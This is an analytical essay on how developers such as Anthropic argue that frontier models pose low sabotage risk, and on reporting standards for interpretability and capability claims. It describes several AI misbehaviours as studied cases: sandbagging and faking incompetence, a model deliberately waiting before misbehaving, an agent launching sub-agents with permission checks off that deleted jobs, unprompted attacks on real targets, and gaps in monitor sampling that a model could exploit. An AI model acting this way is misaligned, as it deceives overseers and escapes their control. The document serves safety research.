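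Anthropic admitted that it was not highly confident in its elicitation on any of these tests and that better prompting might noticeably improve the results. That weakens the third premise, which matters most. Anthropic gave three reasons to doubt that Opus 4 was underperforming on purpose. It had trained the model hard to perform well, which would make sandbagging difficult. People would also use a model less if it seemed unreliable, which would reduce its influence. Finally, Opus 4 fitted a gradual trend, so a model that was faking would have had to go from being unreliable to convincingly pretending to be unreliable in one step. The first reason is good for coding, where Anthropic's training effort was greatest, but weaker for covert sabotage, where its effort was only moderate.

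The ability premise has since eroded much faster than the risk ratings have changed.

| Anthropic report | Main models | Ability on long tasks | Stated risk from misalignment or sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 pilot | Opus 4 | Unreliable beyond tens of minutes | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Highly capable, not fully reliable, at tasks that take a specialist hours | Very low but not negligible |
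| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Highly capable, not fully reliable, at tasks that take hours or days | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | Model 2 somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 | Low |

So the later ratings must depend more on what the models tend to do and on what people would notice. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case, identifying the misalignment risks and explaining how it had dealt with them. The pilot had been practice for making such a case. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but published a *Sabotage Risk Report* on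 the model to avoid relying on that judgement alone.

Developers still argue from inability when they have few other arguments. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups make novel chemical or biological weapons. It called the risk low "but with substantial uncertainty". For automated research, it argued that the model could not easily replace entry-level researchers. Most of its tests were saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to show a limit, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* assessed this argument using other evidence as well, including early measurements of the model's capabilities on a test called MirrorCode. According to a company statement quoted by Axios, Anthropic was even less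 confident by August because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

### The model can do it but doesn't

A propensity argument concedes the ability, so a high score on a hacking test doesn't count against it. The premises are about behaviour:

1. The model does not attempt the harm in tests.
2. The tests include the situations that would tempt it in deployment, including rare ones.
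3. It would behave the same way if it did not think it was being tested.
4. Nothing in deployment, such as a persistent user or further training, will change this.

Here it does matter what the model relies on. If it behaves well because it recognises tests, the third premise is false, so experiments that change whether it recognises them are relevant. So are ablations and natural-valued patches that show what controls the behaviour on realistic inputs. A probe that finds the concept of deception is almost irrelevant, since any model needs that concept to follow a spy novel. The usual mistake is to assume that good behaviour on the test prompts will continue on other inputs.

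When the danger is misuse, showing that a model won't use a capability is nearly as demanding as showing that it lacks the capability. People who want a weapon will try many prompts, so the developer has to show that the model refuses under any pressure they can apply. When the danger is the model acting on its own, the main concern is what it attempts unprompted, and a skill that only an expert could elicit matters less.

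In the pilot, Anthropic claimed only that Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were stable across conversations. It accepted that the model might still do something clearly misaligned in rare, isolated cases. These claims give strong reassurance about plots that need long, reliable execution, but much less about harm that takes one action. Anthropic was least able to rule out a leak of its own confidential information, though it also considered this route the furthest from direct catastrophe.

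The hardest case for a propensity argument is a model that waits before misbehaving. In its April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model might decide it could not risk being caught, and so do nothing noticeable for many months after release. Its clean record would then not be enough evidence of good intentions. Anthropic argued that models up to Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to have adopted this strategy without some earlier model trying it and failing visibly. It also cited experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment.

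Both replies depend on extrapolating from weaker models to stronger ones. Anthropic gave them less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between earlier releases, and because the training experiments had used Claude Sonnet 4 models. That adjustment seems right, but it leaves less evidence for the models that would be best at waiting.

### People would notice

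For a detection argument, the developer has to show that

1. the harmful act, or the computation behind it, produces a signal;
2. a monitor looks wherever the act could happen;
3. the monitor recognises the signal, even if the model or a user tries to suppress it;
4. someone responds before the harm is done.

As with the alarm on signal C, the signal doesn't have to cause the harm, so an ablation showing that the model ignores it isn't an objection by itself. The ablation does matter for the third premise, because the model could learn to hide a signal it ignores without doing worse at the task. The best evidence comes from planting attacks and counting how many the monitor catches. The model's general good behaviour is irrelevant to that count, and the common error is to assume that there were no attacks because there were no alarms.

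Anthropic's detection argument looks weakest on coverage. The company has another model review a sample of its internal traffic. The first two columns below come from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The third gives the number of separate attempts needed for a 95% chance that the monitor reviews at least one, if sampling is random and independent.

| Internal traffic | Share reviewed | Attempts needed |
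|---|---|---|
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | 25% | 11 |
| Completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | 5% | 59 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | About 15,000 |

A monitor reviews every extended-thinking completion from common agent software, rather than a sample. But it may still miss a problem if the agent's behaviour looks harmless. The blogger adds that the incidents behind August's higher risk rating all happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%.

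Anthropic argues that a model would have to make many attempts before one caused catastrophic harm, and that it would be caught at least once. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August document. He points out that Claude had unintended internet access during roughly 141,000 test runs, and that Anthropic found the resulting break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set that contained a fourth incident.

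The answer also can't cover harm done in a single action. In another case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent launched other agents outside monitoring, with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic learned of it from the deletions. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass.

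Outside tests of the monitors are more informative than a list of what they cover. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic also reports, in its September system card for Mythos 5.1, that the model is among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at finishing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

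### What "could plausibly influence" covers

In August, Anthropic defined misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context. As Mowshowitz quotes the definition, a misaligned computation is one that a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. It must also be a computation that "influences or could plausibly influence the model's output", but nobody has to be able to observe it.

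"Influences" by itself would make this a definition about reliance. "Could" extends it, and how far depends on what would have to be different for the influence to occur:

| What would have to be different | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A backup is missing | Signals A and B, either of which is enough | Remove both |
| The model happens to choose another word | A plan raises the chance of a lie from 1% to 10%, but the answer is honest | Compare the probabilities, not the answers |
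| The input is different | Signal D, which some real user's phrase switches on | Search for natural inputs that activate it |
| Someone forces the activation outside its normal range | Signal E, which affects the output only above 1 | Steer it |

The definition should clearly include the first two rows, which are cases of reliance that a crude test would miss. The last row would make almost any computation count, since strong enough steering along most directions changes something, but the word "plausibly" presumably excludes it. The third row is harder because it covers two cases. A plan that the model forms and then drops because the moment is wrong seems to belong in the definition, since the model might carry out the same plan later. A switched-off pathway is less clear, because the definition concerns a computation that the model performs in a given context, and here it performs none.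 Signal C falls outside the definition on every reading.

Under this wording, a developer can't dismiss a scheming computation by showing that deleting it leaves the model's current answer unchanged. But finding a representation of scheming isn't enough to show that a model is scheming. For example, a text about a traitor can activate a model's concept of treachery, and that concept can reasonably influence the model's summary of the text.

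The definition is hard to apply because it assumes an observer with full understanding, perhaps from interpretability tools that don't exist yet. Anthropic excludes honest mistakes, and it believes the deletion on its cluster was one because the agent meant to delete only its own jobs. But there is no record of what the agent was doing, so nobody can tell whether the deletion was misaligned. Mowshowitz also relays an objection from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that a careless model could start other agents, or train a new model, that turn out to be misaligned. The definition wouldn't count the original model's carelessness as misalignment, although the harm could be just as great.

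### One assumption under several arguments

Developers usually combine the arguments, hoping that if one fails another will hold. In April, Anthropic separately estimated the chance that Mythos Preview would attempt something harmful and the chance that an attempt would succeed despite its safeguards. Suppose two lines of defence each have a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If half of each one's failures have a cause that makes both fail together, the chance is about 1 in 200, or 50 times higher.

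Strong covert capabilities, meaning a strong ability to undermine oversight deliberately, are an obvious candidate for a shared cause. A model that had them could look well behaved in an audit and also evade the monitors. Anthropic used tests of covert capabilities as evidence for both of its April estimates. The first claim in the August report is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

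A model that is good at hiding things could also hide how good it is. Mowshowitz makes this objection and notes that the evidence comes largely from evaluations, which a capable model may recognise. Anthropic had answered a version of this objection in the pilot. It monitored the model's written reasoning during the covert tests, so a model faking failure would have to work out that it was being tested without writing this down, and then write out fake reasoning. It would also have to give almost no sign of its motive anywhere else.

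This makes the tests less circular than they look. A model has to deceive to fake incompetence at deception, and one that was bad at deceiving would probably be caught. If each generation is only slightly better than the last, real failures by one generation are evidence that the next can't fake them convincingly. But the argument assumes that the steps between generations are small and that models can't do much without writing it down, and neither assumption is as safe as it was in 2025.

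In July, Anthropic rated misalignment risk as very low, citing in support the covert capabilities it had observed in Claude Opus 5. Three weeks later, in its August report, it raised the rating to low, mainly because of the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Raising the rating anyway was sensible, because the formal argument did not account for the chance that its premises were wrong.

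### How other developers and testers divide the question

To assess misuse risk, developers generally test what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Anthropic does this with a "helpful-only" version of each model, which has no safeguards. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. OpenAI applied the same logic when it delayed Astra, treating its failure to rule out the capability as reason enough to act, regardless of how likely the model was to use it.

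Google DeepMind has also applied inability reasoning to scheming. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues proposed that a model almost certainly can't cause severe harm by scheming if it fails tests of its ability to circumvent oversight and understand its own situation. The models they tested did not show worrying levels of either skill. This kind of safety case doesn't require judging a model's goals, but a model may have abilities that the tests don't reveal, and the case no longer holds once models start to pass.

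Official testers also concentrate on capability, but what they find can also bear on propensity. The UK AI Security Institute ran Mythos 5 with its normal safeguards removed, as one would to find the limits of its hacking skill. Anthropic changed its rating because the model attacked real targets nobody had told it to attack. That is evidence of propensity, but the test conditions were so unlike ordinary use that the rate of attacks can't be used to predict the rate in ordinary use.

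METR instead reviews the developer's argument. For its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. This access matters most for detection arguments, because publishing a monitor's weaknesses could help a model or an attacker exploit them.

### What a clean record in deployment shows

Monitoring real use shows how a model behaves on real inputs, which no test can do. It also covers far more cases than testing and can reveal failures nobody thought to test for. But rare behaviour may not appear even in a large sample.

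Suppose the model does something harmful with probability p each time, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no events in 10,000 cases, the 95% upper bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. Over the next 10 million uses, a rate that high would mean 3,000 harmful events.

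Even this modest bound requires several assumptions. If the monitor would catch only a fraction d of the events, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(dn), so missing half of them doubles it. The number n must count only the cases that someone reviewed. Thousands of completions from one long session are not independent and may count as little more than a single case.

Future use also has to resemble past use. Suppose a model always misbehaves when it gains access to a certain kind of system, which happens once in a million uses. Ten thousand ordinary cases have about a 1% chance of including such an opportunity. The 0.03% bound holds for the overall rate of misbehavior, but not for the rate when the model has that access. A model that chooses when to misbehave deliberately breaks the assumption that future use will resemble past use, which is why Anthropic tests whether its models can take an action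 at a very low rate on purpose.

In internal use, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks, or launching agents without such checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It found no sandbagging or long-term strategic deception. The first result shows that the monitors can catch something and that these workarounds served the user's task. The second is harder to interpret because the detection rate, d, is least known for strategic deception. We can't assume that monitors detect careful concealment at the same rate as clumsy workarounds.

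Rates from audits have the opposite bias. In a post on its alignment blog, Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from how often failures occurred in its test scenarios, because it had searched for scenarios that produced interesting failures and often tailored them to particular models. A model that fails in 20% of runs of such a scenario won't necessarily fail in a fifth of real conversations, or even be worse than a model that fails less often in that scenario.

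An error that Anthropic disclosed in August shows how weak the evidence from a count of zero can be. From May 2025 to April 2026, the contractors who rate its models' answers used the models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so the log showed no alarms. Putting 133 million into the formula gives a bound of about one in 44 million, but d was zero, so the log supported no bound. Anthropic later ran a new classifier over the transcripts it had kept. The classifier flagged 62 transcripts, excluding deliberate safety testing, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

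## What should a report on a mechanism or a capability state?

Nobody could have interpreted the contractors' log correctly without knowing that the recording was off. Readers of results about a model's internals similarly need to know details such as what replaced an ablated component and which prompts the researchers used. In 2026 several researchers proposed standards for what interpretability papers should disclose. Governments and outside experts have drawn up similar rules for reports on capability tests.

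### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to support a causal claim. For example, a patch that changes the output shows that the patched component normally produces that output only if the patch did not open a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a norm from econometrics, where researchers who claim that one thing caused another have to state such conditions. They want authors to

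1. state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim or only reporting an association;
2. name the strategy that supports any causal claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each;
4. give, for each core assumption, a test, an analysis of what would change if it were false, or a finding that would count against it;
5. discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

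Their main complaint is that authors report a good score as though it settled the causal question. Each common score leaves something untested:

| What researchers report | What remains untested |
|---|---|
| Patching an activation changes the output | Whether the effect travelled only along the proposed pathway |
| Steering with an autoencoder feature changes behaviour | Whether the feature is one of the model's own units or one of many possible ways to divide the activations |
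| An algorithm matches the network under swaps | Whether the search found a real match or created one |
| Ablating a concept has little effect | Whether the ablation removed the whole concept |

The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on its size. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

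Lin and Liu audited ten prominent interpretability papers to see whether authors already disclose their assumptions. None had a section for assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, three partly separated them, and two kept them apart. Makelov's and Canby's groups wrote those last two papers to expose failures of such methods.

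Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts can't show how common the problem is. Some of the coding also looks harsh. The audit records no falsifiability test for Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 circuit, but their completeness criterion checks whether the circuit and the model break in the same way. This tests an assumption that Lin and Liu would have had them list, that the circuit contains every route to the answer.

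In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers, and neither found a section dedicated to assumptions in any of them. But they saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, so they would have missed such a section even if a paper had one. Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that authors disclose their assumptions unclearly, but the coding rules or the short abstracts could also explain it.

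A causal claim needs its assumptions whether or not other authors state theirs, so the case for the norm doesn't depend on these counts. In practice, authors might paste the same paragraph into every paper. Lin and Liu accept this risk and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from boilerplate.

Joshi and colleagues offer a shorter checklist. Researchers write down what they measured, which level of Pearl's ladder their method reaches, and which level their wording needs. They then list the alternatives they have not ruled out, the conditions they varied, and the models and tasks to which the claim applies.

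Wording is also hard to regulate with a checklist. This one gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association, but Joshi and colleagues, in their study of 186 published claims, treated "encodes" as a sign of a counterfactual claim, the strongest kind. An author could follow the checklist and still write a sentence that they would have marked as overstated. Their figure of about half is also uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main annotations with human oversight and found a possible overstatement in 53.5% of claims. When the researchers reran the same model with one fixed prompt, the figure fell to 41.9%.

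### Scoring a proposed mechanism

Disclosure lets readers judge the evidence, but it doesn't set out what good evidence would look like. Barez and colleagues propose evaluating every interpretability method on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between the two |
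| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts explain? | Share of inputs on which intervening has a sizeable effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds or paraphrased prompts |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | The three scores below |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | How much more often people predict the model's behaviour correctly with it |

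For causal validity, let M be the average score for the behaviour and S the parts under study:

necessity = 1 − M(S replaced) / M(normal run)

sufficiency = M(everything except S replaced) / M(normal run)

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / sum of |effects on all the behaviours tested|

In the four-signal network, with the cue present and zeros as replacements, the first two scores are

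| Parts | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

The pair scores better than A alone, as it should, but adding the useless signal C does not worsen the score. Researchers therefore still need to check for minimality, as they do with circuits.

A report that gives a part's specificity should also list the control behaviours and give the raw effects, because the ratio depends on how many controls the researchers include and doesn't show how large the effects are. If removing a part lowers the target score by 0.3 and each of two control scores by 0.1, its specificity is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If removing a part lowers the target score by only 0.001 and affects nothing else, its specificity is 1.

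Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a mechanism's necessity and sufficiency with those of random sets of parts of the same size, and reporting all five dimensions and any failures, not just the favourable numbers. They acknowledge that other metrics may be as good, that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary and that human studies are expensive. Even a mechanism that does well on every dimension has been tested only on the prompts that researchers chose to represent the behaviour.

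### Keeping a claim open to correction

Evidence against a mechanism often arrives after publication, as it did for the view that induction heads explain in-context learning. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for their results to be compared.

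Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can attach replications, negative results and criticisms to a claim at any time. It would also record which claims depend on which experiments. If someone found that a probe only recognised individual words, for example, readers could find every conclusion that depended on that probe.

Useful practices from the platform would become guidelines for auditors. The first examples include

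- testing an explanation on held-out and counterfactual inputs;
- using random or complete samples of data and reporting the failures;
- running the method on a null case, such as a random model or scrambled labels;
- repeating activation patching with several sets of prompts;
- checking whether an autoencoder feature stays silent on some examples of its supposed concept.

These guidelines are sensible but broad. An auditor who checks only that a paper follows its probe with an intervention would approve an erasure made too late in the network to affect the step that uses the variable. Lan and colleagues expect more detailed guidelines to develop with experience. They call the current ones minimum requirements rather than a definitive checklist, because passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. They also admit that the platform would be of little use unless many researchers took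 part.

### A standard for claims about self-explanation

A stricter approach is to decide in advance what result would refute a claim. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, does this for the claim that a model draws on what caused an answer when it explains that answer.

Four models answered multiple-choice questions accompanied by a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models and by about 30 in the fourth. When Eftekharizadeh asked the models to explain their choices, three of the four mentioned the cue in under 2% of cases and the other in 6.4%. The models might have ignored the cue while explaining, or used it without mentioning it.

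Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that identified which option the cue had named. The main test erased this direction at the last token of the question, or replaced its value with the one from a run with a different cue. The answer stayed fixed. The effect was the change in the next-token probabilities where the explanation was about to begin, on a scale where 1 is the effect of really changing the cue. What counts as evidence is

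specificity = effect of the cue's direction − effect of a matched control direction

One control was a random direction with the same typical geometry as the activations. Eftekharizadeh made the other by scrambling the cue labels and running the same fitting procedure. Passing required the cue's effect to be clearly different from zero and the control's effect to be less than half as large, even at the upper end of the control's margin of error. The control's effect also had to be within 0.10 of zero, which was easy because every effect was tiny.

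| Model | Size of the effect, as a share of really changing the cue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None detected | Failed |
| Qwen3-8B | About 0.01% | Failed, effect negligible |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28% | Failed, the scrambled direction reproduced 61–76% of it |
| Llama-3.2-1B | About 0.05% | Passed for replacement but not for erasure |

The third row is the most useful for other researchers because the usual kind of control missed the problem. The cue's direction had clearly outperformed a random one, and only the scrambled labels showed that something was wrong. A separate experiment in Qwen3-1.7B copied activations from the answering run into the explaining run. This changed the output by 0.194, but copying activations from a run with a different cue changed it by 0.189. As with Quirke's clock-time head, almost none of the effect depended on the information the researcher wanted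 to transfer.

The pass in the fourth model is doubtful because the edits along the cue's direction were roughly three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and 12 times as large as those along the random one. Their size alone could explain the larger effect. Erasure had also seemed to work in this model on the data used to choose the design, but the effect disappeared on the test data, which is a good reason to settle the analysis before looking at the final results.

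Under Eftekharizadeh's standard, a failure means only "not established". That is the right conclusion because the sentence about the expert remained in the prompt. The models could have read it while explaining, and an edit to one later token would have missed this.

### Does usefulness matter more than a causal account?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team doubts that complete explanations are the best goal. Its paper *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends judging methods on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a real goal such as catching a deceptive model. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring how accurately a few features could reconstruct an activation, but couldn't tell what a better score meant. It learned more by testing a prediction, which proved mostly false, that probes built on these features would work better on new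 kinds of data.

Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They only partly understood what was happening inside the model, but they had shown that the test results could not be taken at face value.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is evidence about other situations only if the task rules out explanations that would work on it but fail elsewhere. They cite the same failure of autoencoder probes as an example, because the training data had not determined which features would carry over. Google DeepMind also warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception.

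The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly discussing different claims. Someone who reports that a tool worked on certain tasks doesn't need a full causal account. But Anthropic's result includes a causal claim, that Sonnet 4.5 had behaved well because it recognised the tests. To support that claim, researchers have to show that the steering did not cause the misbehaviour in some other way, a check that Google DeepMind itself calls a core difficulty. Anyone who wants to rely on a tool in new conditions also needs some idea of why it works.

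### Reporting what a model can do

A low score on a dangerous-capability test may reflect weak ability, weak elicitation or safeguards that blocked the answer, and a reader often can't tell which. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under its elicitation criteria, developers should report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and any changes made to get around them, and should describe their elicitation techniques in adequate detail.

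Other criteria concern the conclusion. Developers should state which results would establish or rule out a worrying capability, what would falsify their overall judgement, and whether they registered these conditions in advance. They should also disclose any notable disagreements and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. If a detail could help someone misuse the model, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement.

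STREAM is voluntary and covers how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could describe a weak attempt at elicitation in full detail and still meet the elicitation criteria. The criteria also concern what a model can do, not how often it does so with real users.

Of the rules discussed here, only the EU's AI Act is binding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with the European Commission due to start enforcing them a year later. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to meet those obligations, and developers can show compliance by other means.

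Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the elicitation duties of developers who sign the Code's safety chapter. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test. The methods must match the abilities of likely misusers and the context in which the developer expects people to use the model. These two requirements can call for different tests, since an attacker may fine-tune a model that ordinary customers only prompt.

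The Code also requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results should carry over to real conditions, and requires developers to describe how they intend the model to behave. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests checking this description against the developer's advertising to see whether it leaves out any intended behaviour. But a description of intended behaviour is not evidence of what the model does, and none of these provisions requires a developer to identify the mechanism behind a behaviour.

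The most recent official guidance on elicitation is *Best Practice* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, the UK and the US. It advises outside testers to record each change they make to their prompts or methods, the reason for it and its effect on the score. The Network warns that elicitation can overfit as well as fall short, so a score can be too high or too low. It recommends the same grading for every model but allows different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability.

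Testers should also keep conditions as close as practical to real use. The guidance excludes the interpretation of results and most problems specific to testing agents. It also excludes propensity tests, so a tester could follow all of it and still have no evidence about how often a model misbehaves.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to benchmark tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft presents its practices as voluntary. They cover choosing and running tests and, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), analysing and reporting the results.

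### Matching the wording to the evidence

None of these documents covers both mechanisms and capabilities. The following table combines their requirements with lessons from the experiments on probes, ablation, steering and elicitation. No organisation has adopted it as a standard.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Required controls | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is readable" | A probe predicts the property on new inputs | Scrambled labels, a baseline with the suspected cue, a model with random weights | This kind of probe can recover the property from these activations |
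| "Can change" | Patching or steering changes the output | Random and scrambled-label directions with edits of equal size, a check for general damage | Setting this state changes the behaviour under the test conditions |
| "Is needed on these inputs" | Removing the mechanism changes the behaviour | Random parts of equal size, several replacement values, unrelated tasks | Without this mechanism, the model behaves differently on these inputs |
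| "Is relied on in deployment" | Removal or natural-valued patches change the behaviour on a sample of real use | All the controls for "is needed", fixed or jointly removed backups, separate results for rare situations | The behaviour relies on the mechanism in the kinds of use sampled, for this version of the model |
| "Can do" | The model succeeds on representative tasks with stated elicitation | The same help for a model without the skill, a correction for guessing and repeated attempts | The model can do these tasks with this much help |
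| "Does" | A rate of unforced behaviour under stated conditions | The number of cases reviewed, the monitor's detection rate, a check on whether recognising a test matters | The model does this at about this rate in similar conditions |

Each row needs its own evidence. A developer can measure how often a model does something without knowing anything about its internals, or find the mechanism without learning the rate. A model can also rely on a mechanism it doesn't need, as GPT-2 does with its name movers, which have backups.

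Negative claims also have limits. A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe could not detect the property. A developer who reports that a model can't do a dangerous task has to state how hard the testers tried and who could try harder.

Consider the sentence "Claude Opus 4.6 refuses harmful requests because it knows it is being tested." It is a claim about reliance, but the evidence is Anthropic's steering experiment, which belongs in the "can change" row. A version that fits the evidence would be:

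"In automated audits, subtracting a direction that separates descriptions of tests from descriptions of ordinary conversations made Claude Opus 4.6 help with misuse more often. Subtracting unrelated directions had much smaller effects."

To claim again that the model refuses because it recognises a test, Anthropic would have to show that the direction represents recognising a test rather than recognising manipulation, and that it affects refusals at the strength it normally has in the model. To extend the claim to deployment, Anthropic would also have to measure the effect in real conversations.
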